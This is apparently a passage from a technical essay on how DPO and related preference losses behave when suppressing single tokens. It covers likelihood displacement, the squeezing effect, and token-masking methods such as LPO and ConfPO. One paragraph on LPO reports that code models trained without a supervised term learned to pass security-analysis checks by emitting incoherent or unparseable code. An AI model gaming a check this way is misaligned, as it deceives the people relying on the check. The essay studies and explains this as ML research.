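Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising one log-probability and lowering the other without this weight. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model produced a few words and then repeated "when". They call this baseline "unlikelihood", but it differs from the loss of Welleck and colleagues. The push of $-\log(1-p_r)$ on the rejected logit is proportional to $p_r$, so it fades to 0.01 when the token's probability falls to 1%. The baseline instead minimises $\log p_r$, which gives a push of $1-p_r$. This grows from 0.21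 at the start of the four-token example to 0.99 at a probability of 1%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, point out that this objective has no lower bound, so training can always reduce it further.

### Reducing the loss to two logits

Suppose now that both answers are single tokens after the same prefix, a chosen token c and a rejected token r. Softmax gives the log-probability of each as its logit minus the logarithm of a sum over the whole vocabulary:

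$$\log\pi(c) = z_c - \log\sum_v e^{z_v}, \qquad \log\pi(r) = z_r - \log\sum_v e^{z_v}$$

The prefix is the same, so the sum is the same, and it disappears when we subtract one log-probability from the other. The same happens in the reference model. The DPO loss for one token therefore simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta s), \qquad s = (z_c - z_r) - (z_c^{ref} - z_r^{ref})$$

The quantity s is the change in the logit gap between the two tokens since training began. It starts at 0, and the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69, however large the rejected token's original lead was. Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

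$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_c} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta s), \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_r} = +\beta\,\sigma(-\beta s)$$

and zero for every other logit. Each step pushes the chosen logit up and the rejected one down by equal amounts.

The zeros come from a cancellation, which is easier to see if we split the loss into a part that raises the chosen token and a part that lowers the rejected one, as Wang and colleagues do for DPO in general. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the logit gradient for the preferred answer, and it reaches every token in the vocabulary, because raising one token's probability means taking probability from all the others. The rejected part has the same form with the opposite sign. Leaving out the shared factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta s)$, the pushes in the four-token example are:

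| Part of the loss | Rejected | Chosen A | Chosen B | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise A | −0.79 | +0.89 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Lower the rejected token | −0.21 | +0.11 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Sum | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The cancellation requires equal weights on the two parts. Wang and colleagues propose changing the relative weights during training, which improved results on ordinary preference data. On single-token pairs, however, this would leave a gradient on the logits of unrelated tokens. For whole answers, the cancellation fails even with equal weights, because once the answers differ, their next tokens are predicted from different text and the sums in the softmax are no longer the same.

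*3D-Properties* (2024) shows that DPO's gradient with respect to the rejected answer's probability becomes extremely large as that answer becomes rarer. But a rare token's probability changes very little when its logit changes, and this offsets the large gradient. The paper concludes that chosen and rejected gradients are on the same scale for individual tokens. In the two-logit formula, where both tokens follow the same prefix, they are exactly equal and opposite.

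### Different outcomes with the same loss

Since s is the only thing in the loss that training can change, outcomes with the same s are equally good by this measure. Each of the following changes to the four-token example gives s = 4, which turns the rejected token's lead of 2 over A into a deficit of 2:

| Change in logits | Rejected | Chosen A | Chosen B | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 78.9% | 10.7% | 6.5% | 3.9% |
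| A +2, rejected −2 | 10.7% | 78.9% | 6.5% | 3.9% |
| Rejected −4 | 6.4% | 47.4% | 28.7% | 17.4% |
| A +4 | 11.7% | 86.7% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| A −3, rejected −7 | 0.7% | 4.8% | 58.8% | 35.7% |

With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.51 for all four changes. After the last change, A is less probable than before training, and the unrelated token has risen from 4% to 36%. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it "likelihood displacement" when the preferred answer becomes less probable while the loss improves.

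If the logits were separate, the equal and opposite pushes would always produce the first of these changes, and the unrelated token would keep its 3.9%. The other three can occur because training changes shared weights, and no term in the loss would correct them.

Even the first change has the disadvantage of replacing one favoured token with another, since A now has exactly the probability that the rejected token had. B has gained nothing because, as Paech and colleagues note, DPO updates only one chosen token per example. If the chosen token varies between examples, the gains may spread over several alternatives, but the loss does not distribute them among alternatives at any one position.

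### How β sets the scale

The weight σ(−βs) starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.1 when βs = ln 9, or about 2.2. For a β of 0.1, that means a change in the gap of 22 logits, and for a β of 1, only 2.2. In the four-token example, the weights develop like this:

| s | Position of A relative to the rejected token | Weight, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 behind | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | level | 0.45 | 0.12 |
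| 4 | 2 ahead | 0.40 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 8 ahead | 0.27 | 0.00005 |
| 22 | 20 ahead | 0.10 | below 0.000000001 |

At the lower setting, the weight has hardly changed by the time the two tokens are equally likely, and training keeps widening the gap long after the rejected token has become the less likely of the two. If the two logits moved equally until s = 22, A would have more than 99.99% of the probability at that position.

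A β of 0.1 is sensible for whole answers, for which Rafailov and colleagues used it as their default. They used 0.5 for summaries, and say they did not meaningfully tune β in the summary tests. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that the loss adds up the changes in log-probability over all tokens of both answers and multiplies the total by a single β. If each answer has 200 tokens, a total of 22 requires an average change of 0.055 per token, which alters each token's probability by five or six per cent. With single-token pairs, the whole 22 must come from one position, which multiplies the odds between the two tokens by about 3.5 billion. Paech and colleagues nevertheless used 0.1 in their main DPO runs on such pairs.

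A high β may instead stall training while the rejected token is still ahead. If the rejected token leads by 6 logits instead of 2, then with β = 1 the weight falls to 0.0025, a two-hundredth of its starting value, by the time the tokens draw level. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.35 at that point. When Paech and colleagues varied β, higher values protected the writing but weakened the suppression.

Some value in between might suit a particular token, but the right value depends on how large the token's lead was, which varies between examples. A lead of 8 calls for a much larger change in the gap than a lead of 1. The loss treats both examples alike because s measures only the change since the reference model, and the loss has no term for which token is currently ahead.

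### Preferences without exceptions

The DPO loss does have a minimum at a finite value of s if raters disagree. If 90% of them prefer token A and 10% prefer token B, the average loss is lowest when σ(βs) = 0.9, which again means a change of 22 logits at β = 0.1 and 2.2 at β = 1. A larger change would raise the loss on the dissenting ratings by more than it lowered the loss on the others. The sampler's training examples contain no disagreement, since the token that begins a banned phrase loses every comparison at its position. The loss therefore keeps falling however large s becomes.

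This weakness also affects whole answers. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts an earlier finding that DPO may learn "under-regularised" policies that give one answer almost all the probability. It describes a remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error. In the form given by *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the loss for a single token would be $(\beta s - 1)^2$. This loss is lowest at s = 1/β, which is 10 logits for β = 0.1 and 1 logit for β = 1, so training has a definite target and the loss pulls the gap back if it overshoots. Like DPO, however, IPO measures the change from the reference model, so at β = 1 an unwanted token that started 6 logits ahead would still be 5 ahead.

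### The effect of the optimiser

Training speed depends on β as well as the weights in the table, because the gradient also contains β as a factor. At the start, the gradient on each logit has magnitude 0.05 for β = 0.1 and 0.5 for β = 1. With plain gradient descent, where steps are proportional to the gradient, and the same small step size for both settings, β = 1 would bring the four-token example level in about a fifth as many steps as β = 0.1. For a token with a lead of 6, β = 1 would need nearly three times as many steps as β = 0.1, because its weight shrinks so early.

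Most fine-tuning runs use adaptive optimisers, which rescale the gradient. RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, divides the gradient for each model parameter by a running average of its recent size. This largely cancels constant factors such as β, so a higher β loses most of its faster start. It also partly offsets the fading of the gradient, because the running average shrinks when the gradients from all examples shrink together. The steps therefore stay larger than the raw gradient would suggest. Within a batch, an example whose weight has fallen to 0.1 has a fifth of the influence of one still at its initial weight of 0.5, but if every example has fallen to 0.1, the model may still be moving at close to its original speed.

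## Why pushing down a favourite token can damage the model

The calculations with four tokens treated the logits as separate numbers, but a real model computes all of them from one internal state. If h is the internal state and $u_v$ is token v's row in the output layer, the token's logit is their inner product, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results:

$$z_v = u_v\cdot h$$

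A training step on a single-token DPO pair adds a small multiple of the internal state $h$ to the chosen token's row $u_c$ and subtracts the same multiple from the rejected token's row $u_r$. It also moves $h$ in the direction $u_c-u_r$, which changes the logit of every token $v$ in proportion to $u_v\cdot(u_c-u_r)$. The logit of a token that appears nowhere in the training example can therefore rise or fall, depending on the sign of this dot product.

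### How the chosen token can lose

Suppose that the state and the rows are single numbers instead of long lists, and that training moves only the state. The pair prefers "No" to "Never". The rows are −2 for "Never", −1 for "No", 0 for "the" and 1 for "Yes", so $u_c-u_r$ is 1 and every step increases h:

| State h | Lead of "No" over "Never" | Never | No | the | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 86.5% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
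| −1 | −1 | 64.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2% | 8.7% | 23.7% | 64.4% |

The lead of "No" over "Never" grows with each line, so the DPO loss keeps falling. The probability of "No" rises at first, but by the last line it is lower than at the start, and "Yes" has become the most probable answer. In this invented example, "Never" is a stronger version of "No", so pushing down "Never" eventually pushes down "No" as well. This fall in the preferred answer's probability while the loss improves is called likelihood displacement.

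Razin and colleagues derived the general condition. They treat the internal state as something training adjusts directly, although in practice it depends on the weights of all the layers below. For a single training example with one-token answers, the log-probability of the chosen token then changes at a rate proportional to

$$\Big(u_c-\sum_v \pi(v)\,u_v\Big)\cdot(u_c-u_r)\;+\;\big(1-\pi(c)+\pi(r)\big)\,(h\cdot h)$$

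The sum is the average row, weighted by the current probabilities. The part with $h\cdot h$ comes from the changes to the rows and is never negative, so it always helps the chosen token. The part before it can be negative. It falls as the rows of the chosen and rejected tokens become more similar, and when other probable tokens have rows that point along $u_c-u_r$.

When the rejected token is the favourite and has nearly all the probability, the average row in this formula is almost exactly $u_r$, so the first part is close to the squared length of $u_c-u_r$. Both parts are then positive, so the chosen token must gain. The risk comes later, once the rejected token has lost most of its probability and the chosen token is competing with the rest of the vocabulary. With a β of 0.1, DPO keeps pushing long after that point.

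### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on having many training examples or long answers, or on the supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes DPO. In October 2024, Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can happen with a single prompt and one-token answers. The prompt asked whether a given statement was something the model would say. They gave each model one pass of supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 such prompts, then ran 100 DPO steps on one of them, with a β of 0.1.

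When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over runs with different prompts. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40. Razin and colleagues call displacement "catastrophic" when probability moves to answers much worse than the preferred one, and "benign" when it moves to answers that are just as good.

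The detailed tables show a less alarming end to the runs. After 25 steps, most of the probability had moved to " no", in lower case with a space in front. After 100 steps, " no" had gained 0.40 and " No" 0.44, so the model had returned to the preferred answer in a different spelling. The headline figure is also the largest fall between any two steps of a run, so the fall need not start from the model's initial state. In Gemma-2B, the reported fall of "No" from 0.65 to 0.44 happened partway through training, and after 100 steps the token's probability was 0.84 higher than before DPO.

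Llama-3-8B showed a similar temporary shift when it learned to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" without the supervised stage. The probability of "Sure" fell from 0.99 to 0.00, and after 25 steps " certain" had gained 0.93. By step 100, "Sure" had gained 0.99 compared with the start. OLMo-1B was much steadier without the supervised stage, and its probability for "No" fell only from 0.98 to 0.85. The experiments show that training on even one pair of tokens can temporarily move probability to an unexpected token, and that the damage depends heavily on when training stops.

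A different spelling is harmless in a one-word answer but could be an error in a story. If probability moved from "Nadia" to "nadia", the model would write "Princess nadia". This might contribute to the spelling errors Paech and colleagues saw in badly damaged models, though nobody has traced those errors to displacement.

The tokens' rows help to explain why probability can move to tokens so far from the preferred one. Razin and colleagues split $u_c-u_r$ into a part along the preferred token's row and a part at right angles to it. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the first part had length 0.16 and the second 3.14, so the step was mostly at right angles to the row for "No". However, the split does not predict how far the preferred token's probability falls. Of the six cases, Gemma-2B had the most lopsided split but the smallest fall.

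### Effects on other texts

Changes to the rows help the chosen token in the training example, but they also affect logits in other texts. If training subtracts a multiple of h from the row of "voice", the logit of "voice" after another prefix, with internal state h′, falls in proportion to $h\cdot h'$. Razin and colleagues found that this inner product was positive for every pair of their 1,000 prompts in all three models they tested. Those prompts shared a template, so the states in unrelated texts may be less alike.

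This spread is welcome for a name like "Elara", because the model should use the name less everywhere. But examples that reject "voice" in "Her voice was barely above a whisper" can also make the word less likely in sentences that have nothing wrong with them. The damage grows if many examples reject the same harmless token.

One training example can also counteract another, most obviously when a token is chosen in one and rejected in the other. Razin and colleagues show that a second example can lower the probability of the first example's chosen token even if neither of its two tokens appears in the first example's pair. This can happen if the second example's chosen token is already more probable than its rejected token after the first example's prefix. For instance, raising the probability of "Freya" after one prefix can lower the probability of "Nadia" after another.

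### Similar answers and the CHES score

For longer answers, the internal states matter as well as the rows, since each answer leads the model through a different series of states. Razin and colleagues condensed this into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To compute it, we add up the internal states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, which gives a total $H^+$, and do the same for the rejected answer to get $H^-$. The score is

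$$\text{CHES}=H^+\cdot H^- - H^+\cdot H^+$$

The score is the overlap between the two answers' totals minus the overlap of the preferred answer's total with itself. A higher score predicts more displacement.

Razin and colleagues tested the score by ranking the examples in UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs, and training models separately on groups of 512 examples from five points in the ranking. The preferred answers always lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores. Two simpler measures, including the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, failed to identify the harmful examples.

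The clearest practical consequences appeared when Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests. They had each model write two answers to every prompt and marked refusals as preferred. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training against one refusal had made the models less likely to refuse in general, much as pushing down "Never" had also pushed down "No".

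These results come from small models from 2024, and Razin and colleagues used the largest learning rate at which the loss still fell, which probably made the effect stronger. They do not claim that the effect always occurs, and they note that many developers have used DPO successfully.

The CHES score cannot rank the examples used for phrase suppression. When both answers are single tokens after the same prefix, the model predicts them from the same internal state. $H^+$ and $H^-$ are then identical, so the score is zero for every pair, including "No" and "Never". Finding risky pairs of single tokens would require comparing their rows in the output layer.

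### The squeezing effect

Another explanation of the damage considers only the downward push. When training pushes down an output that is already unlikely, most of the probability goes to whatever the model already favours. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) calls this the "squeezing effect" and attributes it to improperly applied gradient ascent, which here means raising the ordinary training loss on a rejected output, or equivalently minimising its log-probability. Ren and Danica Sutherland described the effect in an earlier paper.

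This follows from the softmax. Minimising $\log p_r$ pushes the rejected logit down by $1-p_r$ and every other logit up by that token's probability. Suppose training rejects the unrelated token, instead of the favourite, in the earlier four-token example. One step of size 1 reduces the unrelated token from 3.9% to 0.8%, but it also raises the favourite from 78.9% to 89.5% and nearly halves the probabilities of A and B, although the loss does not target either of them.

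The outcome is different when the rejected token is itself the favourite, as at the start of an overused phrase. If training repeats the same kind of step, still treating the logits as separate numbers, the probabilities develop like this:

| Steps | Rejected favourite | A | B | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 10.7% | 6.5% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 65.9% | 18.3% | 10.1% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 38.5% | 36.7% | 16.4% | 8.5% |
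| 6 | 7.1% | 67.5% | 17.7% | 7.7% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 98.1% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

Up to the fourth step, there is no squeezing, because the favourite loses probability and every alternative gains. This is what phrase suppression should achieve. Once A has overtaken the rejected token, further pushing moves almost all the probability to A. B ends with less than a quarter of its original probability, and A becomes a stronger favourite than the old one was. The squeezing effect is therefore a reason to stop pushing down a favourite soon after it has lost its lead, rather than a reason never to push it down.

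DPO also pushes the chosen token's probability up. Razin and colleagues proved that if the internal state stays fixed and training changes only the output layer, DPO on a single one-token example can never lower that probability. The upward push cancels the squeezing, as the derivation for single tokens also showed. Displacement does occur in real models, so squeezing cannot fully explain it, and movement of the internal state must be part of the explanation. The proof covers only one training example. Even with the state frozen, multiple examples could still interfere with each other through the rows of the output layer.

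Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, still regard squeezing as the main source of instability when DPO trains models that process images and text. They argue that DPO reduces its push too slowly for answers that are already fairly unlikely. The reduction is indeed slow for single tokens at a β of 0.1. But the unwanted push on other logits that they want to limit cancels out in a single-token pair, so their explanation applies better to whole answers.

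### The downward push over a whole training run

The displacement formula and the squeezing argument describe a single small step. Wang and colleagues studied the effect of the downward push over a whole training run and warn that extending the single-step account to DPO "can be misleading".

The method takes the finished model's answers to held-out prompts and tests them on copies of the model saved earlier in training. For each copy, it computes how a step on the upward part of the loss, or on the downward part, would change the probability of those answers. A positive score means that this part was moving the model towards where it ended up.

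When models of 1.7 and 2.8 billion parameters were trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, the effect of each part depended on the prompts. On prompts that resembled the training data, the upward part did most to move the model towards its final answers, and the downward part had no clear effect in that direction. On prompts from another dataset, the upward part drove this movement early in training while the downward part opposed it. Later, the downward part drove it and the upward part opposed it. Removing the downward part early, or the upward part late, made the finished model's answers worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that the opposing part provides useful regularisation at these times by restraining the other.

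This contradicts the idea that the downward push in DPO is mainly harmful because it squeezes probability into the favourite. It is easier to reconcile with the work of Razin and colleagues, who measured whether preferred answers lose probability, while Wang and colleagues measured movement towards the final answers, whatever those were. A model can move steadily towards its final answers while the preferred answers in the training data become less likely. Scores for this movement would also be high in a run that ended in collapse, so the comparison of answer quality is stronger evidence that the downward push helps.

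None of these runs used single-token pairs. The changing weights that Wang and colleagues propose shift from the upward part to the downward part, so with single-token pairs they could end in the kind of rejected-only training whose results appear in the last lines of the squeezing table.

### Training on rejected outputs alone

Rejected-only training is attractive for phrase suppression because it needs no list of good alternatives. Plain gradient ascent, its crudest form, has a loss with no minimum, so training has no natural stopping point.

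Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. Researchers developed it for machine unlearning, which tries to remove private or harmful information from a trained model. Wang and colleagues explain that it behaves like gradient ascent with a weight that shrinks as the rejected output becomes less likely than it was in the reference model. Leaving the preferred answer out of the DPO loss produces such a weight. Scaled to start at 1, it is

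$$w=\frac{2\,\pi(r)^\beta}{\pi(r)^\beta+\pi_{ref}(r)^\beta}$$

How well the brake works on a single token depends on β. For a favourite that starts at 78.9%, the downward pushes on its logit are:

| Loss | Push at the start | Push when the token has fallen to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Weighted as above, β = 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Weighted as above, β = 1 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

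At a β of 0.1, the weighted version is nearly as aggressive as gradient ascent. Like DPO, it needs a higher β for a single token than for a whole answer.

Whatever the value of β, the other tokens share the lost probability according to the probabilities they already have, so the runner-up gains most, as in the squeezing table. In the unlearning runs of Wang and colleagues, the downward push alone moved two small Llama models steadily towards their final answers. The training data contained no preferred answer, so the target came from the models' existing preferences. If the second choice after "Elara" is another overused name, rejected-only training will promote it.

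### Remedies and their limits

The most common remedy for displacement is a supervised term on the preferred answer, $-\lambda\log\pi(c)$, which rewards the model for making that answer more probable in absolute terms. Razin and colleagues prove that this term always pushes the preferred answer's log-probability upward, and in their refusal experiment it prevented the drop. With single tokens, however, it also pushes down equally good alternatives, such as B in the four-token example, until the chosen token, A, has all the probability and becomes the new favourite.

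Razin and colleagues describe DPO-Positive as a variant that gives extra weight to the preferred answer only while its probability is below the initial value. This prevents displacement in the strict sense but does little to protect the rest of the vocabulary. If training lowers only the favourite token's logit, the preferred answer becomes more probable, so the extra weight never applies, however much an unrelated token also gains.

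Zhang and colleagues instead weaken the downward push on rejected answers that the model already considers unlikely. They multiply the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the answer's average log-probability per token. On COCO, a standard image-captioning test, their method scored 142.6 on the CIDEr measure, compared with 136.9 for ordinary DPO. The timing of such a factor would suit an overused phrase, because it would be near 1 while the phrase is common and shrink as the phrase becomes rare. But the upward push would keep its full strength, so the two pushes would no longer cancel on other tokens. As the factor approached zero, the loss would act increasingly like a supervised term.

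Filtering by CHES score leaves the loss unchanged and removes the examples most likely to cause displacement. In the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, filtering raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did, but they kept only the 5% of examples with the lowest length-adjusted scores. By the settings they describe, that is about 18 of 370 examples. With batches of 32 and one pass through the data, the model would have made one update, compared with twelve on the full set. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training less, which would be consistent with refusal rates dropping again when they kept more than 15% of the examples. Less training cannot explain the whole result, because refusal rates rose above their starting level. The filter cannot distinguish between single-token pairs, because they all score zero.

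## Choosing which tokens of a longer response carry the training signal

Filtering removes a risky preference pair altogether. A more precise approach keeps the pair but selects which of its tokens contribute to the training signal. Researchers have mostly developed this approach for full answers, where one preference label covers hundreds of tokens but only a few of them account for the preference.

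### One verdict for many tokens

*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks for the numbers 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order, and then for the first number in the sorted list. The preferred answer sorts them correctly and gives 99. The rejected answer lists 22, 13, 99, 5 and 1, and gives 1. Most of the words in the rejected answer are fine, but the preference label applies to the whole answer and does not show that the numbers are the problem.

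DPO sums the changes in log-probability over all tokens of each answer, but the tokens of a shared opening cancel out. Both answers open with "The numbers arranged in descending order would be". These tokens follow the same text in both answers, so the loss adds and subtracts the same quantities. After the first difference, the cancellation is no longer exact. Both answers later contain "first number in the new arrangement is", and DPO makes these words more likely after the correct list and less likely after the wrong one. The two effects partly offset each other because they act on the same weights, but what remains has little to do with sorting numbers.

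Answers to the same prompt can share a lot of text. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* reports that only 69 distinct tokens made up 55.1% of all response text in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of human comparisons of chatbot answers. The same tokens made up 85.9% of the text that the two answers in a pair had in common.

FTPO avoids the problem by ending the text where the two continuations diverge. Methods that keep whole answers need a rule for choosing tokens.

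### Masks from known differences

The choice is easiest when the preferred response is a copy of the rejected one with only the faulty part corrected. Code offers many such cases, since replacing a single function call can remove a security flaw. Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) developed localised preference optimisation (LPO) for this purpose in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write about 10,000 pairs of insecure and corrected Python programs, with explanations of the flaws. Security-analysis software still found issues in 37.4% of the corrected programs, and in 12.7% after GPT-4o had revised them once using this feedback.

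A standard comparison tool then marks the tokens that differ between the two programs. If the insecure version calls "yaml.load" and the corrected one "yaml.safe_load", the marks cover the function name and leave out the identical code around it. They form two masks, $m^+$ for the preferred program and $m^-$ for the rejected one, with a 1 for each marked token and a 0 for every other. Writing $\pi(y_t)$ for the probability of token t given everything before it, and |y| for the length of a response, the loss is

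$$\mathcal{L}_{LPO} = -\log\sigma(\Delta-\gamma)\;-\;\alpha\sum_t (1-m_t^+)\log\pi(y_t^+)$$

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\sum_t m_t^+\log\pi(y_t^+)\;-\;\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\sum_t m_t^-\log\pi(y_t^-)$$

The first term adapts SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model. SimPO scores each response by its average log-probability and trains the model to score the preferred response higher by a margin of γ. LPO computes these scores from only the marked tokens. The second term is ordinary supervised training on the unmarked tokens of the secure response. Hasan and colleagues set β to 10, γ to 5.4 and α to 0.05.

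They added the supervised term because models trained without it learned to pass the analysis software's checks by producing code that was incoherent or could not be parsed. The preference term may have pushed so far because its formula divides by the full length of the program, even if the mask covers only a few tokens. With 5 marked tokens out of 200 in each program, the two sums of log-probabilities would have to differ by 108 before Δ reached 5.4 and the push fell to half strength. No realistic amount of training produces a difference that large, so the push hardly fades.

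Hasan and colleagues trained four models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters, first with supervised fine-tuning on the secure programs and then with LPO. They report that insecurity fell by 19 to 40%. These figures are percentage points and match the averages over the four models, which range from 19.6 points on the paper's own test set to 40.0 on Security Eval, a public one. The reductions for single models range from 13.6 to 53.2 points.

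The tests on StarCoder2-7B show which parts of the method matter:

| Training | Insecure programs (Security Eval) | Tasks solved in one attempt (HumanEvalX) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| Supervised stage only | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| Supervised stage, then LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| LPO without masks | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| LPO without the supervised term | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| LPO without the explanations | 12.2% | 18.8% |
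| LPO without the supervised stage | 12.1% | 35.5% |

Without masks, the method is the same as SimPO and achieves nothing beyond the supervised stage. Removing the masks also removes the supervised term, since no unmarked tokens remain. But removing only that term made the programs more secure, so the masks must account for the improvement. The supervised term preserves 11.5 points of coding ability but lowers security by 3.4 points. The explanations, which the model writes before the code, protect coding ability even more. Hasan and colleagues believe that both keep the model from overengineering its code for the sake of security.

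The paper's introduction also says LPO improves code quality by 3 to 10%. In the results section, that range applies to training on the dataset in general, and LPO's own gain over the untrained models is about 3 to 6 points, most of it from the supervised stage. On MBXP, another coding test, all four models solved fewer tasks in one attempt after LPO than after the supervised stage alone, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. On HumanEvalX, three models gained slightly, but Mistral-7B fell from 37.1% to 28.7%. Confining the preference signal to a few tokens therefore did not fully preserve the models' performance on other tasks, even with a term added for that purpose.

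### Searching for decision points

Many rejected answers have no corrected version, but a program can check whether they succeed, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known solution. It can then look for the tokens that changed the chance of success. Microsoft introduced this method, called pivotal token search, in its December 2024 technical report on the Phi-4 model. Hasan and colleagues describe it as estimating how much tokens contribute to the probability of the whole target response and focusing training on the relevant ones.

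Suppose a model has written half of a solution and would reach the correct result in 70% of attempts to continue from there. If it then writes "divide" and the chance drops to 20%, that word is the decision point, even if many wrong statements follow from it. Pairing "divide" with an alternative that keeps the chance high, such as "multiply", would give a single-token preference pair.

Each estimate takes a lot of compute because the model has to finish the text many times. With 100 attempts, a chance near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and testing every token of a 500-token solution at that precision would take 50,000 attempts. A program could reduce the work by testing widely spaced positions first, then testing the positions between them only where the chance changes.

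Step-DPO works with larger units. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method finds the first incorrect step of a wrong solution and contrasts it with a correct continuation of the same beginning. The correct steps before the error carry no penalty, but a person or a strong language model has to locate the error.

The same kind of estimate could show how often the first token of a banned phrase, such as "voice", leads to the rest of the phrase, a figure missing from the Antislop experiments.

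### Selection by the model's confidence

ConfPO needs neither a corrected version nor a test of success. It uses the probabilities that the model computes during training anyway, and selects a token if its probability is no higher than the average for its response:

$$\pi(y_t)\;\le\;\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_i \pi(y_i)$$

The method averages the log-probabilities of the selected tokens and otherwise uses the SimPO loss. In the sorted-numbers example, "22" is two tokens. The rule may select the first "2", because several other numbers could have appeared there, and skip the second, which is easy to predict.

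Yoon and colleagues chose this rule because low-probability tokens tend to have large gradients. The softmax largely explains this, since the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its logit is one minus its probability.

A token can have a large gradient without mattering for the preference, so Yoon and colleagues trained models on only the low-probability or only the high-probability tokens. Both versions learned to tell preferred from rejected answers in the training data. But training on high-probability tokens brought little or no improvement on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge model compares answers to 805 questions with reference answers. Training on low-probability tokens worked better than training on all tokens.

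In the main experiments, on four models, ConfPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 0.3 to 2.1 points over SimPO, after a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. Adding the same token selection to DPO raised the win rate by 5.2 and 4.0 points on two models. The selection kept about 40% of the tokens at the start of training and 45 to 49% at the end. When Yoon and colleagues selected the same number of tokens at random, the win rate fell 3 to 4 points below SimPO's, so the benefit does not come simply from training on fewer tokens. ConfPO also reached higher win rates than SimPO at the same KL divergence from the starting model, which suggests that it made fewer irrelevant changes to the model.

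### Masking frequent tokens

*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* selects the tokens once, before training. It counts the tokens in 4,000 preference pairs and gives zero weight to any that makes up more than 0.2% of the response text. For Llama 3, this removes 50 tokens from the DPO sum, including "the", "of", punctuation, formatting marks and line breaks. These tokens still serve as context, and their probabilities can still change because training on the other tokens alters the model's shared weights.

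To check that frequent tokens carry little information about quality, the researchers removed tokens from pairs of answers and had a reward model choose the better answer in each pair. Its choice matched the human label in 67.8% of cases with complete answers, 61.4% with the frequent tokens removed, and 56.7% with the same number of tokens removed at random. With only the frequent tokens left, the match rate was 51.7%, barely above chance.

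On AlpacaEval 2, the mask raised the length-corrected win rate over ordinary DPO by 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.6 for Llama-3-8B. The best competing method, which takes its token weights from a reward signal, was 1.4 and 1.1 points behind. The results for other mask sizes on Llama-3-8B are harder to explain:

| Tokens masked (approximate) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 50.4% |
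| 25 | 48.2% |
| 50 | 53.1% |
| 100 | 42.7% |

Masking the 25 most common tokens worked worse than using no mask, though it should have brought part of the benefit of masking 50 if those tokens contributed only noise. The test on which a mask of 50 did best also supplies the main result, so some of the reported gain may come from picking the best of several settings.

### Weights from gradients

GAW-PO, a method from Dutulescu and colleagues, tests each token of the rejected answer for the interference behind likelihood displacement. It computes the gradient of the token's log-probability, which is the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more likely. If this direction is similar to the one that makes the preferred answer more likely, penalising the token will also make the preferred answer less likely.

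The method takes the inner product of the token's gradient with the gradient of the preferred answer in the same pair, and also with the average over all preferred answers in the dataset. The larger of the two is the score $s_t$. The token's term in the rejected half of the DPO sum is then multiplied by

$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_i |s_i|}\right)$$

where the maximum runs over all tokens in the rejected answer. Dutulescu and colleagues describe weights that can approach 1 for tokens in conflict with the preferred answer. By this formula, however, the fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. Even the most harmful token loses at least a quarter of its usual penalty.

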